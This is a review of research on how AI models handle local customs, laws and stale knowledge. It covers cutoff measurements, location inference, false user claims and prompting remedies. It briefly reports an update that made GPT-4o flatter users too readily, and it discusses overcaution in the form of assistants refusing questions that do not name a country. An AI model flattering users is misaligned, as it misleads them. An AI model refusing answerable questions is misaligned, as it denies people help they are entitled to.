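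The cause was the training text, in which more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New collections of web pages contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. The same probably happens with advice. If hundreds of websites copied an etiquette guide in 2015, one revised page from 2025 may have little influence on what the model learns.

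Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this measurement on newer models, which allows a comparison of three dates for the same model:

| Model | Training text ends | Year implied by tense | Best-predicted Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| Olmo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

They treat the last column as a poor estimate of when the training text ends. It is more useful as a measure of which version of a frequently revised source the model learned best. GPT-J's version is recent because its developers included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times in the training data.

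The Wikipedia method needs access to a model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* needs only the model's answers. Its 1,713 questions cover news from 2021 to 2025 that a model could hardly have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates when scores fall abruptly. The table compares those dates with the cutoff the developer declared and the one the model gave when asked. The last column shows how often the model declined to answer questions about events after the final fall.

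| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Scores fell | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

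Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one two years earlier than even its measured cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that partial cutoffs, like the one in February 2023, may come from separate stages of training. But scores for models from nine companies fell that month, so the cause may instead be the questions or the web text that all the companies used.

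Three of the four models declined most questions about events after their cutoffs, so models can sometimes recognise that they lack knowledge. News questions make this fairly easy, because many contain a date and the models had been instructed to write "I don't know" if unsure. Questions about manners or safety rules often contain no such clue. When asked whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, Llama 3.1 70B applied older and less protective US standards without expressing any doubt, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The answer was both out of date and local, but this is a single example from an old model.

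Neither study estimates a separate cutoff for etiquette, slang or attitudes. The variation between sources is well established, but how far a model's knowledge of manners lags behind its knowledge of news is unknown.

### Knowing where a user lives without using it

Users often reveal their location indirectly, for instance by mentioning a shop or a phone number. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use such clues. Its dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows.

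They chose units of measurement because most countries have a clear standard. The right answer for a French user is in degrees Celsius, and for an American it is in degrees Fahrenheit. The clues to the user's country ranged from none to an explicit statement:

| Version | What the conversation reveals |
|---|---|
| No clue | The question alone, or a chat with neutral details |
| One clue | For example, the name Antoine |
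| Two clues | The name and a phone number in the French format |
| Explicit | "I am from France" |

In one test the models had to name the user's country, and in another they had to answer the question. With one clue, the best model from each of four families named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two clues almost every time. With no clues, these models used the right unit 30% to 60% of the time, because a guess is often correct, but this figure rose much more slowly than accuracy at naming the country as clues were added. Stating the country explicitly narrowed the gap between the two accuracy rates for every model except Llama 3.2 11B.

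The instructions told the models to suit their answers to the user's cultural background, so nothing indicated that adapting the answer was unwelcome. The models did better when they could reason before answering. When the instructions also told them to work out the user's background first, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country, or more often. These models could therefore identify both the user's country and its units, but did not reliably combine the two without help. Even with this help, small models chose the right unit less often than they identified the country.

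These results are strong evidence that models have knowledge they don't use, but they may exaggerate the problem in current assistants. The only commercial model tested was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap, fast model, and leading models often reason before they answer. The models also had to give a single value and unit, so they couldn't give both scales, as a good assistant might. On the other hand, units are simpler than manners, which vary within a country and have no official table to consult.

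The models' defaults were also inconsistent. When given no clue, they mostly declined to name a country, and when they did guess, they most often chose the United States. They usually gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use. A model's default place can therefore change with the subject, even within one set of questions.

Other studies found that models also failed to use relevant knowledge when the clue to the country was the language of the question. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Across seven models, accuracy was usually at least 10 percentage points higher when an English question included a phrase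 such as "I live in Turkey" than when the same question was in Turkish with no country named. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, removed most of the gap.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English. An English question can therefore fail to bring out something the model has learned.

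Naming the country only partly solves the problem. When Eriksson and colleagues named each society, models still understated the differences between them by more than half on average.

### Text that leaves its origin unsaid

People rarely mention what their readers take for granted, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. An American advice column can recommend a 20% tip without adding "in the United States", so a model may learn the figure without learning where it applies. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase in text than "people breathe", which can lead a model to treat murder as the more likely event. That study is about descriptions of images, so it gives only indirect support for the same effect in advice about manners.

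Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labelling text with its origin helps. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same English-language news. For one model in each pair, they put the web address, country and continent at the start of every article. The other model got only the articles. They then asked both models questions such as which agency publishes census figures, once for each of two countries with different answers. The prompts gave both models the country, so only their training differed.

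The researchers counted how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both countries:

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Missing labels are therefore one cause of the failure, but they explain only a small part of it in this experiment. Tripling the model's size helped far more than adding labels did. Labels could matter more for etiquette, because a news article usually names cities and politicians that reveal its origin, while a page about table manners may contain no such clue. Their effect could also differ in leading assistants, which are many times larger than these models. Both possibilities are conjecture, and so is the assumption that advice pages usually leave out their country, since none of these studies measured how often this happens.

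### Does post-training reward direct answers?

The people who rate answers during post-training may prefer a short, firm reply to one full of conditions, which would plausibly explain why models leave their assumptions unstated. A model trained on those ratings would learn to pick a country and answer. Wang and Suresh found that telling models to give only one answer tripled the share of English replies based on US rules, which fits this explanation. But the researchers gave that instruction, and the experiment did not measure what raters reward.

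The best available comparison partly contradicts the explanation. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with questions that didn't name a country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" In the 11 non-English languages, an average of 50% of replies contained the answer that is correct for the United States, although that answer was also correct locally in only 26% of cases. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the US Constitution.

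Such complete replacements made up 6.5% of replies. In another 17.5%, the model gave a correct local answer but added the American one. The researchers also compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions included the American answer more often, but they also listed more valid answers per question and covered countries that share a language more evenly.

Post-training therefore made these models less direct in one respect, because their answers covered more places. Part of their higher US score comes from those longer lists, which may be more useful than a single local guess to someone who hasn't named a country. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show the effect of any particular reward.

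Post-training can also teach models to admit ignorance. In van Adrichem and colleagues' test of regularly changing facts, the pretrained Olmo 2 models never declined to answer, while the fine-tuned ones declined more than half the time. Raters may still reward confident answers to questions that don't look uncertain, which would help explain why models seldom ask where a user lives. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with rewards that favour firm answers and one without, and comparing how often each states its assumptions.

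### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and unexpressed doubt

The same wrong answer can come from three faults. Suppose a user in Copenhagen mentions paying in Danish kroner and asks how much to tip, and the assistant replies "20%". The assistant may never have learned Danish tipping customs (missing knowledge). It may have learned them but failed to connect them with the currency (unused knowledge). Or it may have been unsure but given a firm figure (unexpressed doubt).

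A few further questions can help to tell these apart:

| Fault | How to detect it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The answer stays wrong when the question names Denmark and the date | Newer or more local training text, or retrieval |
| Unused knowledge | The answer becomes right when the question names Denmark, or when the model first works out where the user is | Stating the place and date, or reasoning in steps |
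| Unexpressed doubt | The figure changes when the question is repeated, but the wording stays firm | Training the model to express doubt, ask or abstain |

Models probably lack some knowledge of customs that vary within a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested models on customs that differ between regions of India, and all scored between 49.5% and 52.6%. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 explained too much. The study suggests that the model elaborated on a general picture of Indian culture because it lacked the regional detail.

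CAPRI gives the clearest evidence that models don't always use what they know, because the same models could identify the country and, with guidance, choose the right unit. The Chinese court cases that Huang and colleagues studied show a similar pattern for time. Models often applied the new law to old events, even though they usually knew when each law applied.

Unexpressed doubt is harder to establish. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the news questions about events after its measured cutoff, despite being instructed to admit ignorance. It may have been uncertain without saying so, or it may not have been uncertain at all. Asking the same question several times can help distinguish these cases. If a model recommends tips of 10%, 15% and 20% on different attempts, the variation shows uncertainty that it could learn to express. If it recommends 20% every time, training it to report doubt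 will do little, because it has none. This false certainty is especially likely when a long-standing rule has changed, so the model would need another reason to check, such as the knowledge that tipping customs change.

The wrong remedy can also make an assistant less useful. If a model has learned Danish practice but declines to answer whenever a question names no country, it avoids mistakes while also refusing questions it could have answered because they mention kroner.

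## When should an assistant answer, ask, look something up or defer?

An assistant should ask about a missing place or date when a wrong guess would harm the user much more than the question would inconvenience them. It should look up any rule that may have changed since its knowledge cutoff. If it can guess the place with some confidence, or a mistake would do little harm, it can answer immediately and state the place and date the answer covers. When people in the same place disagree about a norm, it should describe the range of views. Members of a community usually know its customs better than a model does, but small models often repeat false claims about customs as fact.

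### Who has the missing fact?

If a traveller asks how much to tip without naming the country, the assistant can ask, because the traveller knows where they are. A tenant usually doesn't know whether tenancy law changed last month, so the assistant should check a current source. If the tenant hasn't named the country either, the assistant should find out which one it is before searching.

| What is missing | Who or what can supply it | Suitable response |
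|---|---|---|
| Where the user is, or when the events happened | The user | Ask, or name the assumed place and date |
| Whether a rule has changed | A current source | Look it up |
| How one family or small community does things | Its members | Defer to them |
| Which side is right about a contested norm | Nobody | Describe the range of views |

Deferring here means relying on someone better placed to know, such as the user, a host or an official. Suppose someone asks, "Should I send flowers to my colleague's funeral?" Flowers are usual at many Christian funerals but not at traditional Jewish ones, and some families ask for donations instead. A good reply would be, "I'd check the funeral notice first, as the family may have said what they'd like. If it doesn't mention flowers, they're welcome at most Christian funerals, but a condolence card is safer if the family is Jewish." The assistant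 gives usable advice without asking the user any questions, and defers to the family on what they want.

When a norm is contested, as with tipping at an American self-service kiosk, the assistant can say that some customers tip and many don't, and leave the choice to the user. Asking which state the user lives in would not help much, and a search would mostly find the same disagreement.

### Comparing the costs of a guess, a question and a scope statement

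A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask something live in the default place. A wrong answer costs 10 units of money, time or embarrassment, and a clarifying question costs 1 unit of effort. (All the costs and probabilities in this example are invented.)

If the assistant assumes the default place without saying so, 30% of users get the wrong country's rule, for an average penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Asking is better because it has a penalty of 1, provided that the user replies and the assistant then gives the right answer.

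A third option is a scope statement, which specifies where and when an answer holds, such as "In the United States, 20% is usual." Suppose reading it carries a penalty of 0.1 and 80% of the users who would have been misled notice the mismatch. The average penalty is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7, lower than for either alternative. If only half notice, it rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.6, and asking is better.

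In general, let p be the probability that the default place is right, L the cost of an error, q the cost of a question, s the cost of a scope statement and d the share of errors that it lets users catch. The average costs are:

- Silent answer: (1 − p) × L
- Question: q
- Scope statement: s + (1 − d) × (1 − p) × L

With the numbers above, a scope statement is better than a question if users catch more than 70% of errors. This calculation leaves out the effort of writing back to correct the assistant. If each correction adds a penalty of 1, the statement's average penalty rises from 0.7 to 0.94, and users must catch more than about 78% of errors for it to remain better. Nobody seems to have measured what share of errors users actually catch.

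The best choice also depends on the stakes. The next table keeps p at 70% and changes only the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Silent answer | Question | Scope statement, 80% caught | Scope statement, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 6.1 | 15.1 |

A clumsy toast at a dinner might do 2 units of harm, while giving up a valid objection to an eviction might do 100 or more. Guessing is better than asking for the toast, even if the assistant doesn't say it is guessing. But it should ask about the eviction, because even if 80% of users noticed a statement of the answer's scope, too many would still be left with the wrong law.

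Clues in the conversation change p. If a user mentions paying in Danish kroner, Denmark might be 95% likely. If an error has a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.5 for answering without naming the country and 0.2 for adding a scope statement that catches 80% of errors. Asking is no longer worthwhile, so the assistant should give the Danish figure and say that it applies to Denmark.

The calculation only works if the assistant's estimate of p is well calibrated. An assistant that is 95% sure of a place but right only 70% of the time would answer silently because it estimates an average loss of 0.5, when the actual average is 3.

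Knowing the place doesn't guarantee a right answer either, as Eriksson and colleagues showed. Suppose a model is right about local custom 80% of the time once it knows the place, and its default answer is wrong everywhere but the place it assumes. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, compared with 4.4 for answering without asking. Asking is still better, but two thirds of its expected loss now comes from the model's errors about local custom, which only a lookup or a better-informed person can reduce.

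### Estimating whether a rule has changed

The assistant also needs to know how likely its knowledge is to be stale. If a rule changes at an average rate of λ times a year, and the model's knowledge of it ends t years ago, the probability that it has changed at least once is:

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−λt)

If a rule changes λ times a year on average, it stays the same through a short period with probability 1 − λ × (length of the period in years). Multiplying these probabilities over t years gives exp(−λt) as the periods become very short, so the chance of at least one change is 1 − exp(−λt). λ is 0.1 for a rule that changes once a decade and 0.5 for slang that changes every two years.

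| Average time between changes | Stale after 18 months | Stale after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14% | 39% |
| 2 years | 53% | 92% |

The five-year column may apply sooner than a developer's published cutoff suggests, because a model's knowledge of some sources can lag years behind that date. If its knowledge of etiquette lagged by three and a half years, that knowledge would be five years old 18 months after the cutoff.

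These probabilities can go into the cost rule. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and a search a penalty of 0.5, and that the search corrects a stale answer 80% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Searching is worthwhile when 0.8 × P(stale) × 10 exceeds 0.5, or when P(stale) exceeds about 6%. P(stale) reaches that level after about eight months for the once-a-decade rule and about seven weeks for the slang.

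Stating an answer's scope helps less when the answer may be out of date than when it may be local. A user in Copenhagen can see at once that American advice doesn't apply, but a user who reads "as of January 2026" can't tell that the rule changed in March. The date mainly helps users who already suspect a change or are willing to check. When the assistant can search, it should usually check for changes itself.

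### Is a constant rate of change realistic?

The formula assumes that every rule in a category is equally likely to change and that the chance is the same every month. The second assumption is false for laws, because a new code such as China's can replace several statutes at once, and many tax thresholds and minimum wages change on a fixed date each year. An assistant that knows of such a date should use it instead of an average rate.

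When the first assumption fails because rates vary within a category, the formula overstates the share of stale rules and understates the risk for the most changeable ones. If ten of 100 rules change about once a year and the other ninety never change, the average rate is 0.1 changes per rule per year. The formula then predicts that 14 rules will be stale after 18 months and 63 after ten years, but the real figures would be about 8 and 10. Each of the ten changeable rules has a 78% chance of being stale after 18 months.

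In half of the Thai court cases from the 2010s studied by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, a cited section changed within five years. If that rate stayed constant, 75% of cases would be affected after ten years and 98% after thirty. But only 67% of the Supreme Court's decisions, some of which date back to 1935, cite a provision that lawmakers have since amended or repealed. This is consistent with some sections changing often and others hardly ever, but it is weak evidence because many of the decisions may be recent.

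A proper test of whether rules change at a constant rate would take a set of rules with dated histories, such as the sections of a statute, and plot the share still unchanged, on a logarithmic scale, against time. A constant rate would give a straight line. A curve that flattens suggests a mixture of changeable and stable rules, and sudden drops suggest reforms that changed many rules together.

Some customs don't fit the formula because they change gradually. The usual American tip rose over decades, so no single date separates the old rule from the new one. For these customs, the assistant needs to estimate how far its figure is likely to be from current practice. Slang probably becomes less likely to change as it ages. A word that has kept its meaning for fifty years seems less likely to change next year than one that appeared last month. The formula's percentages are rough guesses, so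 it is best used to rank which answers need checking.

### When a user describes a local custom

Users sometimes tell an assistant about a custom it doesn't know, and the assistant must decide how far to believe them. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when such a claim is false in *The Culture Within*. They built 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries using the Cultural Atlas, the source of the rules in *NormAd*. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. The documented custom is to open it later, but the researchers told the models: "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving."

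Three fairly small open models wrote advice for each scenario, and two other models judged whether it matched the documented custom. The table gives the share of answers that matched.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country or custom | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country only | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and true custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
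| Country and false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The false claim often kept the models from using knowledge they still had. In a sample of scenarios that they answered correctly when given only the country, adding the false claim cut the share of answers that matched the documented custom to 26% for Llama, 18% for Gemma and 53% for Qwen. When the researchers blocked access to the claim while the models generated their answers, Llama and Gemma recovered the right answer in 89% and 86% of these cases. A similar intervention on Qwen restored the right answer in 93%.

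The models restated the false custom as fact in 58% to 85% of answers. Of the answers that did not fully match the documented custom, only 5% to 14% expressed any doubt.

How the prompt presented the claim mattered more than whether it was true. Arif and colleagues kept the wording of each false custom and changed what surrounded it:

| Presentation of the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
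| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| No source given | 18% | 15% | 48% |
| Attributed to hearsay | 31% | 45% | 86% |
| Followed by the user's own doubt | 43% | 60% | 91% |

The percentages again show how often the advice matched the documented custom. These models followed the guide almost regardless of what they knew, though it is sensible to give a guide more weight than hearsay. An outdated web page found by a search could therefore mislead them more than a passing remark from a user. Qwen's 91% probably overstates its knowledge, because each false custom was the opposite of the true one, so doubting the false one also hinted at the right answer.

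### How far should an assistant trust local testimony?

No user in these prompts said "I live here". A claim from a resident would be better evidence than an unattributed one. Suppose a model is 70% sure that people in a country open gifts later, and a resident says that they open them at once. If residents would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the probability that the resident is right rises from 30% to 77%. If the model had been 98% sure that people open gifts later, the probability would rise only from 2% to 14%. An assistant should therefore defer most where its knowledge is weakest, which again requires good calibration.

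How much a resident knows depends on the subject. Speakers of a dialect are the best authority on what their slang means. Residents know their family's etiquette well but may assume the whole country shares it. They are less reliable about what other people think, like the landlords who wrongly believed half of their peers would refuse an unmarried couple. On law, the official text outweighs any user's account. The German landlord who rejected the emailed objection was local and sure of the rule, but it had changed seven weeks earlier.

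The resident and the model may also both be right. If the Indonesian user says that her family opens presents at once, a good reply would be: "Then I'd open it when they do. I'd expect other hosts in Indonesia to put the present aside for later." The assistant accepts what she says about her family without extending it to the whole country.

Arif and colleagues also tried to train models to resist false claims. Fine-tuning only on correct answers for each country improved the models' knowledge but made them less resistant. Under a false claim, the share of matching answers fell to between 4% and 15%. Adding examples in which the answer corrected a false custom raised the share to between 85% and 92%, and to about the same level for countries not in the training data.

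When the stated custom was true, the improved training roughly doubled the share of answers that failed to match it, from 5–7% to 10–13%. Whether the training is still worthwhile depends on how often users are wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the published scores imply that the original models would give better advice overall when fewer than about 7% to 9% of claims are false. Many claims from residents about their own customs may be that reliable, but claims from anonymous web pages may not be.

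The harm would also fall more on minorities, because their real customs often contradict the usual description of their country and so look just like false claims. The researchers warn that a model trained to resist such claims could dismiss people who accurately describe their own community. The test could not measure this because it always treated the Cultural Atlas's national description as the right answer. Larger commercial models may also behave differently.

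### Would assistants ask too many questions?

People want answers from an assistant and would soon stop using one that asked about country, region, age and religion before explaining how to word a condolence card. If a request leaves five details open and each question carries a penalty of 1, asking about all of them carries a penalty of 5, which is more than the penalty for a silent guess in the main example.

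A detail is worth asking about only if it would change the answer and a wrong guess would matter. Many everyday norms are similar nearly everywhere, so an assistant can say whether it's acceptable to shout in a library without asking which country the user is in. When a detail does matter, it often settles several questions. For example, the user's country determines the emergency number, the tipping custom and the tenancy law. Instead of asking, the assistant can also give short answers for the two or three most likely places and let the user pick.

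Questions are more disruptive when an assistant works alone on a long task, since the user may not reply for hours. OpenAI expects its models to fill in details themselves in such work while carefully controlling real-world side effects. For instance, an assistant could draft a letter for the most likely country, note the assumption at the top and wait for approval before sending it.

### Guessing from a name or a language

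An assistant that guesses a user's country from their name will be wrong about many emigrants and their children. The name Antoine, one of the clues in the CAPRI test, could belong to someone in Montreal or Boston. Language can mislead in the same way, since someone who asks about overtime in Mandarin may live in California.

An assistant that considers only the average harm of a wrong guess will miss part of the harm. If it always assumes a location that is right for 70% of users, it is right every time for those users and wrong every time for the other 30%, who have to keep correcting it. Being treated as a foreigner in one's own country can also be insulting, even if the advice is harmless.

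Ignoring every clue would also force users to spell out things they have already made obvious. Clues about where someone is, such as a currency, a phone number or a local government office, are better evidence than clues about ancestry or upbringing. An assistant can use weak clues to decide which countries to mention or whether to ask, but it shouldn't use them to choose which law applies without saying so. If the Mandarin speaker gives no other clue, the assistant can reply in Mandarin and ask where they work.

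### Customs that harm someone

Deferring to local custom could lead an assistant to help with cruelty or discrimination. A landlord might say that everyone in town turns away tenants from a certain ethnic group. Even if that is true, it is only a descriptive norm, a fact about what people do, and doesn't make the practice lawful or fair. The assistant shouldn't help the landlord do the same.

Accurate knowledge of a harmful custom can protect people. Suppose a woman says that in her community, relatives cut off wives who report violence. If the assistant ignored this because the custom is wrong, its advice could put her in danger. It should take the risk seriously, help her plan around it, and tell her where she can get confidential help.

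An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat a custom as harmful merely because it is unfamiliar. Before objecting, it should be able to say who is hurt and whether they had a real choice. By that test, it will rarely have reason to object to a rule about where guests sit at dinner, but it may well have reason to object to one that decides whom a teenager must marry. When a case remains disputed, the assistant should describe the disagreement, including the views of the people the custom affects.

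### Do newer attitudes deserve preference?

The purpose of a question determines which attitudes matter. Someone who wants to know what Americans think today needs the newest evidence. Someone choosing words for a grandmother's birthday needs to know what her generation finds polite, and a novelist writing about 1975 needs to know the manners of that year.

It is harder to say what an assistant should do when a user asks what is right. Newer attitudes sometimes reflect better evidence, or the views of people whom earlier generations ignored. But opinion can follow fashion or propaganda, and Daryani and colleagues found six countries whose values moved one way and then turned back. A model that always adopted the latest view would have changed its position twice without any new argument for doing so. The date of an attitude is weak evidence of its merit, so the assistant should present the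 reasons on each side.

A related mistake would be to advise people according to where society seems to be heading. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The revision favours asking or stating assumptions in many of the situations above. According to Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, models should cover all the possibilities of an ambiguous request if they can, and ask for clarification as needed. An earlier version, which he described in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, already had a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

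A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context, such as earlier conversations, saved memories, files and search results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that models should weigh the benefit of using such information against the risk that it is out of date or misread. Models should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action could have serious consequences, they should disclose their assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

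Under the same principles, an assistant would treat a city that a user mentioned two years ago as possibly out of date, and a country guessed from a name as an inference. KIberblick adds that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the October revision, models should also follow relevant social norms by default. The revision places this under "care", alongside attention to the circumstances of those affected, and lists minimising harm as a separate value. The two would conflict if a local custom were harmful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that earlier, in August, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. Both changes are relevant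 when a user repeats a false claim about a custom or relies on an outdated law.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic relies more on judgement and character than on rules. Its main document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), plays a central part in training its Claude models. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists calibration among the parts of honesty that the constitution asks for. According to Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, the company also wants Claude to show nuance and sensitivity amid "moral uncertainty and disagreement". That approach suits contested norms better than picking a side. Anthropic regards excessive caution as a risk "just as real" as harm or dishonesty, so an assistant that refused every question that didn't name a country would also fall short of the company's aims.

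Both companies' principles leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz complains that in many of OpenAI's new examples several considerations already favour the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. The choice is difficult when a user asks about tipping and gives only one weak clue to the country, because it depends on estimates of how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

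Models also don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o agree with and flatter users too readily, although OpenAI's guidelines prohibited sycophancy. A model with that fault would probably also accept a user's mistaken account of a local custom.

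## How much do a stated date, a stated place and live search help?

Telling a model which country to answer for usually brings its answers closer to those people there would give, but the model can only use what it has already learned. Stating the date does little to improve answers from memory, although it may make the model more likely to search. Search can supply a rule the model never learned, but a single outdated page can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Developers can use all these measures without retraining the assistant.

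### Telling the model which country to answer for

Cultural prompting means adding a line such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" to a model's instructions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues introduced the method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024). They put survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the answers with nationally representative data. When they named no country, all five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country brought the newer models' answers closer to the survey data for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

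In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. They used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and measured how far each model's answers lay from each country's position. They also had software try many wordings of the instruction, keep the one that worked best on some countries, and test it on others. The table gives average distances, so lower is better.

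| Instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| "You are a citizen of ..." | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Best automatic method | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

The plain instruction cut the average distance by 29% to 56%. Some improvement was likely, since one default answer can't be close to every country. With an automatically chosen wording, GPT-OSS 120B's answers moved 4.3 units closer to Jordan but only 0.1 closer to the United States, which they already resembled by default. Some wordings improved the average but made answers worse for particular countries.

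Luther and Brown found clearer failures in *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025). They gave eight models a 24-question survey that measures six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. They then added up the gaps between each model's scores and a country's real ones. The table shows how naming the country changed the total gap across all eight models.

| Country named | Change in the gap |
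|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When told to answer for France, every model gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. Llama 3.1's answers moved away from the named country's scores in five of six cases. These models may have a mistaken picture of some countries, which naming the country can't correct. The survey is a rough measure, though, because the average answers to 10 of its 24 questions varied by only about a point across models and countries.

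*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) also compared naming the country with changing the language. Asking six models in Chinese instead of English brought them 15% closer to China's scores. Naming China in an English question brought them 30% closer, but doing both brought them only 22% closer. GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were always at least 20 points per dimension away from China's scores, on average. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, likewise found that the effect of naming a culture may depend on the model.

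Cultural prompting therefore helps only when a model already has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it. These tests cover values and attitudes, and the benefit may be smaller for everyday manners, where models understated the differences between societies even when Eriksson and colleagues named each society.

### Listing the relevant customs before answering

A model that knows the country must still work out which of its customs matter in a given situation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, gave this job to a separate model. Their system works as follows:

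1. The researchers collected 610 short statements of customs from 124 countries and regions.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into 1,290 scenarios. In some, nobody has acted yet, while in others a person follows or breaks the custom.
3. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a scenario and write down the custom behind it. Because some characters break the custom, the model can't simply copy what they do.
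4. When a user asks a question, the trained model lists the customs that seem to apply, without answering.
5. An unchanged second model receives the question and the list, and writes the answer.

In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the list leads the second model to mention suitable clothing as well.

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that supplies the relevant norms for each question. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the answers and another model graded them. The table shows how many answers included at least one of the supplied norms, and the average share of an answer's claims about norms that matched the supplied ones.

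| Help given to Qwen3.5-4B | Answers with a supplied norm | Matching claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 32% |
| Reasoning in steps first | 58% | 38% |
| Training on sample answers | 59% | 39% |
| List written by an untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 75% | 47% |
| List written by NORMCRAFT's trained model | 77% | 53% |

An untrained copy of the answering model produced most of the improvement just by listing the norms first. Qwen3.5-4B must therefore have been able to list many customs that it left out of its direct answers, so this method also helps the model use knowledge it already has. The share of matching claims rose too, so the model was not just adding norms at random.

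A human check also suggests that the separate step matters more than the training. Two people scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system wrote them. They found a supplied norm in 51% of the unaided answers, 73% of NORMCRAFT's, and 75% of those produced when an untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote the list after seeing three examples. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

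NORMCRAFT's lists helped all 14 answering models tested, raising the share of answers with a supplied norm by 14 to 36 percentage points. Small models generally gained most, and none had more than 27 billion parameters, so leading assistants may benefit less. The norms also have to fit the situation. When the researchers instead gave Qwen3.5-4B the three closest matches from the training collection, it did slightly worse than with no help.

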